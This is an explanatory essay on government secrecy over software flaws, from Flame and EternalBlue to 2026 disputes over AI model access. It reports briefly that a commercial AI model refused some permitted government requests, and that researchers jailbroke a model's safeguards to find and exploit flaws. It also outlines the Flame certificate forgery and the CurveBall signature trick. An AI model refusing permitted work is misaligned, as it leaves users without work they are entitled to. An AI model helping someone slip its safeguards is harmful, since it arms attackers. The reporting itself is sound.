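Secrecy about contracts can mislead even the buyer. In 2023 the New York Times reported that an American contractor had secretly bought another NSO product, a phone-tracking tool called Landmark, for the US government days after the export restrictions. The White House said it knew nothing about the deal. The FBI investigated which agency had used the tool and found that the FBI itself had. It said the contractor had misled it about where the tool came from.

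President Biden had just signed an order that barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware if it posed a significant security risk or if foreign governments had abused it. In 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded spyware company that competes with NSO. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025.

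## 2005 to 2025: software flaws and attacks kept for use

Companies like NSO Group can sell a way into a phone only while its software contains a flaw that its maker has not fixed. Intelligence agencies also look for such flaws, and each time they find one they must decide whether to report it or keep it secret. The makers of a spying program called Flame kept secret a weakness that let them forge Microsoft's signature. The NSA kept another flaw secret for use in a tool called EternalBlue, which leaked and was then used by two foreign governments in some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

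### Flame's forged signature

In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had found Flame on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It copied documents, took screenshots and recorded conversations through the microphone. It could also spread to other computers in the same office by posing as Windows Update. Flame carried a valid signature from Microsoft, which Windows requires before it installs an update.

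Its makers obtained the signature by attacking MD5, an old hash function that reduces any file to a 128-bit digest. Two files with the same digest form a collision, and a signature on one is equally valid for the other. Finding a collision by chance takes about 2^64 trials, but in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found MD5 collisions far more quickly. Their method produced pairs of files that differed only in a few meaningless blocks. In 2007 the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens and two colleagues published a more dangerous kind, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker writes two different openings and then calculates endings that give both files the same digest.

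MD5 processes a file in blocks of 512 bits and updates an internal state after each block. The attacker tries random additions to two files until the difference between their states is one he can cancel. He then adds calculated blocks, each of which cancels part of the difference, until the states match. Biham and Shamir had followed differences through DES in much the same way.

Flame's makers used the method on certificates, the digital documents that tie a public key to its owner and state how the owner may use it.

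1. They prepared two certificates. One was an ordinary licence for Microsoft's remote-access software, and the other allowed its holder to sign Windows programs.
2. They calculated additions that gave both the same MD5 digest. To do this they had to predict the serial number that Microsoft's licensing server would put on the first certificate, which depended on the exact millisecond of issue.
3. The server signed the ordinary licence automatically, and they copied its signature onto the other certificate.

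A technical presentation, *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, estimated that the collision probably took 10 to 100 times as much computing as a 2008 demonstration in which Stevens and others forged a website certificate using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. It left open whether Flame's makers had a faster method or more computers.

Stevens had only the forged certificate to study, since nobody outside had its harmless partner. But collision blocks work only with certain differences between the two files, so he could try each known difference, calculate what the missing partner's state would have been, and check whether the two states ended up equal. They did, which proved that someone had used a collision. He had expected to find the attack he had made public in June 2009, but the details did not match. The design "required world-class cryptanalysis", he said in a statement from his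 institute, CWI. Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much more of the method from the same certificate in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015).

The forged certificate dates from February 2010. Flame's makers probably started work on their attack before June 2009, since they would have had little reason to design their own once they could use a published one. They may have been ahead in technique, but the public already knew that chosen-prefix collisions were possible. In June 2012 the Washington Post cited unnamed Western officials who said the United States and Israel had built Flame together. Neither government confirmed this.

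Whoever built Flame knew for at least two years that Microsoft's server was signing certificates with a broken hash function, which put every Windows user at risk. The "nobody but us" argument for keeping the flaw secret would have been weak, because other skilled teams could have adapted Stevens's published attack, and versions of Windows older than Vista would have accepted the ordinary licence as permission to sign programs, even without a collision. Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates within a week of Flame's discovery.

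### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a mistake in SMB, the system that Windows computers use to share files and printers over a network. Windows miscalculated the size of one list in an incoming message and wrote past the end of the memory reserved for it. An attacker could send a carefully built message that used this mistake to run their own program on the other computer. The attack did not require a forged signature, and the computer's owner did not have to click on anything.

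Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former officials and employees who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017. They said the NSA had used it for more than five years. Emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to Fish DOD with Dynamite* (2017) quotes one who called the intelligence it produced "unreal" and another who said using it "was like fishing with dynamite". The American military ran the same vulnerable software throughout the early years of the NSA's use.

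Early versions of EternalBlue often crashed the target computer, which could have alerted its owner. NSA staff nicknamed the tool "EternalBlueScreen" after the blue error screen Windows shows when it crashes. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report, but the agency kept it.

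The agency lost control of the decision in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. How the group got them is still unknown. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* reports that the agency warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. Ullrich (2017), in *ETERNALBLUE*, noted that Microsoft had not named who reported the flaws and had listed them as not used in any attack. Customers therefore had little reason to treat the update as more urgent than others.

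On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 machines, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British government later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

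NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence spread it through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya reused EternalBlue, as The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) pointed out, but it also stole passwords from memory, so it could spread to computers that had the fix.

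The fix had been available for 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so the victims' slowness to install it was also to blame. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, many more computers would have had the fix by 2017. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, replied that reporting every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools after seeing them used against its own computers, rather than stealing them. Each time an agency exploits a flaw, it therefore risks revealing it to the target.

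### How the US government decides

Since 2010, the US government has had a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for use. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier infers from the reported dates that the NSA probably found the EternalBlue flaw after the process began. But an interagency board may never have considered the flaw at the time. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the NSA reviewed its own discoveries between 2010 and 2013 but did not send them to the National Security Council as intended.

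The process was secret until 2014. That April, two teams independently discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read fragments of memory from many of the world's websites, including passwords and private keys. Bloomberg News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this, and revealed that the process existed to support its claim that the government would have reported such a serious flaw. No document has since confirmed Bloomberg's story.

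Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, describes the steps.

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the board's secretariat and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the members cannot agree, they vote.
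4. If they decide to report the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If they keep it, they reconsider every year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using a flaw it has kept, the members have one business day to decide again.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

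In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a new charter for deciding whether to report software flaws or keep them secret. It put the National Security Council in charge and gave seats to ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce. The NSA runs the secretariat. Members must weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They must also consider the flaw's value for intelligence, whether another method would work as well, and how relations with companies and allies would suffer if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The default is to report the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. According to FCW's *White House goes public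 with bug disclosure policy* (2017), one official said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by reporting flaws.

The main gap in the process is its exemption for flaws that agencies buy under non-disclosure agreements or receive from foreign governments under similar terms. Sellers want such agreements so they can sell the same flaw again, which means other buyers may already have it. Sometimes the government does not learn what the flaw is. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

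Officials have long said that they report about 90% of the flaws they find, without giving totals. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government reported 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process and 10 were ones the government had decided to keep in earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. When Zetter wrote in early 2025, these were the only annual figures the government had published, although the law required them for earlier years too.

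The appendix does not give the number of flaws the government kept. If the government reported 90% of new flaws, its 29 reports imply that it kept about three. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released would be more than three years' worth of kept flaws, released at once. The board may have been clearing out an old stock, or it may have kept a larger share in some years than officials suggested. The figures don't show which, and they exclude the exempt flaws.

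The duty to report these numbers is the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. A president can change the rest and need only notify the intelligence committees. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, also doubts that the board can judge the risks well. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to find out who has built its code into medical devices or cash machines.

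### A flaw the NSA reported

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows 10 and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it, which the agency had never before allowed. The flaw, which researchers named CurveBall, let an attacker forge signatures that Windows would trust. Flame's makers had also forged such signatures, but doing it with CurveBall took only a trivial calculation.

In an elliptic-curve signature system, everyone uses the same base point G. The signer picks a secret number d and publishes the point Q = dG. When Windows checked a certificate against the ones it already trusted, it compared Q but not the base point. An attacker could therefore copy a trusted company's Q and supply a different base point. The simplest choice was Q itself. Since 1 × Q = Q, the matching secret number was 1, and the attacker could sign anything in the company's name.

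Researchers published working demonstrations of the attack within about two days of the fix, so the NSA could hardly have claimed that nobody else would be able to exploit the flaw. The agency did not say when it had found the flaw or whether it had used it first. EternalBlue had also damaged the agency's reputation, which may explain why it wanted the credit.

### Britain and China

GCHQ published an outline of its own process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre considers each flaw first. Difficult cases go to a board, usually chaired by someone from the Centre, and then to a committee under the Centre's chief executive. GCHQ reviews each flaw it keeps at least once a year. Britain's network defenders have more formal influence than American ones, but they belong to GCHQ, and no department for business or trade has a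 seat. Unlike the American process, the British one is checked from outside by the judges and inspectors at IPCO. Britain has not published annual totals.

Since September 2021 China has required companies that make or sell digital products there to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is ready, or share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

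There is good evidence that these reports reach Chinese intelligence, but less evidence of what it does with them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council that the ministry shares them with a national emergency response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft linked a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers to the new rule, but the timing alone does not prove a connection. More telling evidence dates from 2017, when the company Recorded Future studied a Chinese flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. It found that the database usually published flaws faster than its American equivalent, but was slow to publish those that hackers were using. After the company pointed this out, the database's operators changed the dates on many of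 the late entries.

The product's maker normally learns of these flaws too and starts fixing them. The Chinese rule therefore gives the state a head start of days or weeks on many flaws, whereas the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself for years.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how often others discover it independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one. Two studies published in 2017 estimated the rate of rediscovery, and their results seemed to conflict.

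The RAND study mentioned earlier, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), used data from a private group that had built 207 working attacks between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart, who called the group BUSBY, searched public records and found that outsiders had revealed about 40% of the underlying flaws over the whole period. In a typical year, outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws that were still secret at the start of the year. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature that RAND tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the program's code was public, reliably predicted how long a flaw would last.

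In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They then looked for flaws that two separate parties had reported before a fix came out. Their first version, which Schneier summarised that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a rate of 15% to 20% a year. After removing Chrome duplicates that came from a single automated testing system or from one person reporting twice, they arrived at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

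If outsiders find a share r of the remaining secret flaws each year, the chance that they still haven't found a given flaw after five years is (1 − r)^5. Small differences in r therefore matter a great deal over time.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Still exclusive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, typical year | 5.7% | 75% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 56% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | 51% |
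| RAND, implied by average life | 13.5% | 48% |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15% to 20% | 33% to 44% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 29% |

The RAND row for average life comes from the study's other main result, an average life of 6.9 years. If the risk of discovery stays constant, as RAND's model assumes, outsiders find about 13.5% of the flaws each year. This agrees with RAND's direct observation that half the flaws had become public after about five years. RAND based these survival figures on 127 flaws that were clearly either still secret or publicly known. For the lower rate it used a larger group, which included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. The yearly counts also varied widely. For a flaw in software that people still use and maintain, an even chance of remaining exclusive for five years is probably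 a better estimate than three in four.

The two studies also measured different things. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted working attacks and may have searched in places and ways that others did not. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs whose makers pay for reports of flaws, so many people were searching the same code, often with the same tools. They could observe rediscovery only until a fix came out, and more than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android arrived within a month, so extending their rate over five years gives only a rough illustration. They dropped an earlier estimate that rediscovery of the American government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of zero-days found in use, because nobody outside the government knows how those flaws differ from ordinary ones. The Shadow Brokers leak provides limited evidence, since outsiders had already found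 and fixed one of five serious flaws in it.

Both studies probably overstate how long a flaw stays known to only one party, because they could count only discoveries that someone reported or published. Neither would include a foreign agency's discovery of the same flaw if the agency kept it secret.

RAND reasoned that reporting a flaw may protect users only modestly because an attacker can usually find another. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chrome and Firefox, found instead that discovering and fixing flaws made it harder for attackers to find more.

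AI has probably made these estimates too low for newer flaws. The data in both studies end by 2017, when skilled people still did much of the searching by hand. AI models can now examine large amounts of code quickly, and people who run the same model on the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws, as people using the same testing tools already did. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

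Agencies can also use AI to replace a lost flaw more quickly. An agency then loses less by giving one up, but it can also build a larger stock. Nobody has yet published a rediscovery rate for the period since these models appeared. If the rate rose to 50% a year, outsiders would have found half of an agency's secret flaws before the American board's first annual review, and only about 3% would still be known only to the agency after five years.

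## 2024 to 2026: early access to AI models and power over their release

Private companies built the AI models that now search code for flaws. There is no public evidence that any intelligence agency has trained a frontier model, so agencies have had to buy or borrow them. In 2026 the US government also fought one company over what the military could do with its model, arranged to see new models before the public did, and briefly forced two of them off the market.

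### What agencies use AI for

Agencies used narrower kinds of AI long before chatbots. The NSA relied on machine learning to search recorded speech, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has software that picks out vehicles and ships in satellite images. The CIA built a chatbot to summarise public information for analysts.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 the terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

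Those terms show only what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic does not know much more about what the military actually did, because it cannot see the questions that military users ask the model. The government's uses of Claude are mostly secret, even though anyone can buy a version of it.

President Biden tried to set general rules in a national security memorandum in October 2024. It told agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, and an accompanying framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The memorandum also assigned the NSA to test, in secret, how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the earlier executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of everything done under that order.

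A year later, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the policy. He instructed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Suppliers could no longer set their own limits beyond those in the law.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. It held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, but the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic first drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding to.

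Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained both bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei did not think Claude was reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

A promise to obey the law might not prevent mass surveillance. Agencies already buy Americans' phone locations without a warrant and consider this legal. Until recently, they needed people to identify each phone's owner and interpret its movements, which limited how many phones they could examine. A capable model could do the same work for millions of phones. Agencies have also relied on secret interpretations of the law, as the NSA did for years when it collected telephone records.

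The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more calmly that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the voters, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission whenever it wanted an exception.

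The Pentagon could have avoided any veto by buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But the Pentagon could not switch quickly, because Anthropic had been the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and other contractors had built Claude into their products.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to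 it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

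### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, using two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

Michael set out the Pentagon's written justification in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

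On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand. Michael's emails damaged the government's case. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin could not reconcile this with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable risk.

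Lin also held that the law before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, did not cover Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. A company does not do this by openly insisting on the terms of its contract.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

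On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the way Anthropic trains Claude. He reasoned that teaching the model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating its design. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why.

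Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings are partly compatible, because they concern different laws and the D.C. Circuit majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the law in her case. They conflict over retaliation, which Lin found proven and the D.C. Circuit rejected.

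The technical evidence also partly supports each side. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Pentagon is already running, so the memorandum's most alarming scenario had little basis. But a future version could refuse work that the Pentagon considers lawful. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Testing would probably catch many such refusals, but not necessarily all, before the Pentagon relied on a new version.

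On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

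For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Two days after the government's filing, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". It also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

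### Mythos Preview at the NSA

A Pentagon agency was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that the company was a danger. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it limited access to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release.

Two unnamed sources said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One source said the agency was among the organisations using Mythos that Anthropic had not named, and one said the model was also being used more widely within the Defense Department. The NSA did not respond to questions. British intelligence agencies have acknowledged that they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced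 models.

Neither source explained what the NSA does with Mythos. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. The NSA could do the same, or look for flaws to exploit abroad. Each new flaw it found in widely used software would call for an equities decision on whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, so the agency may now face many more of these decisions.

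Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before it let outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The agencies' lead over the public was therefore about two months at most, much shorter than GCHQ's in cryptography or the Air Force's in telescope optics. But Fable had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary users did not get everything that the agencies had.

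Anthropic disclosed that Mythos existed and chose to restrict it, so the government did not have to conceal the model or force the company to hold it back. The NSA benefited from that choice. Lin treated the government's eagerness to work with Anthropic on Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. That inference is reasonable, though officials could distrust a supplier and still decide that they needed its product. Michael took roughly this position in May, when he called Mythos a "separate national security moment".

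### The order of 2 June

Mythos made officials want a regular way to see such models early. The White House drafted an order in May, but Trump called off the signing because he did not want to slow innovation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

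The Federal Register published the text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out the following process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
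3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and they get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

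The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long the partners can have it before the public does, so ordinary customers may wait considerably longer than a month.

The order also leaves open what the government may do with a model during its 30 days. It provides for confidentiality, protection of the developer's intellectual property and requirements on use, but does not spell any of them out. The benchmark exists to measure danger, but an agency with a model for a month could also use it to search foreign software for zero-days, and the order's text does not clearly forbid this.

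Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing or approval system. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or to be among the partners who get early access to other developers' models.

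The clause against licensing is also narrow. It establishes only that this section of the order does not create a licensing power. The government could still use powers it already had under other laws, and it did so ten days later.

### The letter that shut down two models

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5.

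Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department can send one without first writing a general rule or asking for public comment. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

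Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign countries, because it would still have had to identify foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. It said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone. When export rules limited encryption in the 1990s, Netscape could still sell Americans the version of its browser with strong encryption.

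Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The letter did not explain what had prompted it. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards (known as jailbreaking) and use its full ability to find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them. If that was right, the government had a serious reason to act quickly, because anyone could use Fable, including foreign intelligence services.

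Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, publicly known flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic thought no company could make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress had written into law.

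The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect Anthropic from a sudden ban. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned of something the tests had missed or overreacted to a rival's complaint.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in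 Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The exemption let about 100 organisations use the model again, including some that run critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable. The same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models to a small group of partners first. It hoped to make them widely available within weeks.

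The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, whereas its retreat on encryption took more than three years. But in 1996 the department was trying to restrict programs that people all over the world already had. The 2026 models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so hundreds of millions of users lost access within hours of a single letter to the company.

### Reviews that nobody can check

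Officials finished the voluntary framework under the June order by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or reveal that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

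By October some critics no longer considered the arrangement voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing new models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

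The administration did publish a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives of AI companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, bring in outside evaluators and make a board committee responsible for the results. The accord has no legal force and does not create a government auditor. It accompanied a 29 September order requiring agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

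In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

This comes from one outlet, which does not name the models, say when the government acted, or identify its sources for the claim. The legal basis is also unclear. Officials may have issued orders, or companies may have agreed to requests because they wanted contracts and feared another letter like the one in June. "Pulled back" might refer partly to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The general claim is plausible because the June order gave the NSA the central role in judging new models and the framework is secret.

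VandeHei approved of the cooperation but could not see why the government hid it. Keeping the tests secret has an obvious purpose, because a published benchmark would show attackers which abilities worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score well. Hiding that the government has blocked a model is harder to justify, because customers and competitors cannot challenge a decision they have never heard of, just as Americans could not challenge the secret collection of their telephone records.

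Intelligence officials have also gained a larger formal role. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Axios calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force), and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei inferred that the NSA's hidden work on AI had almost certainly influenced the choice. The NSA had also joined discussions that led the government to ask AI companies to pause some cryptography research.

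### China's draft export rules

China proposed its own controls on 16 October. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

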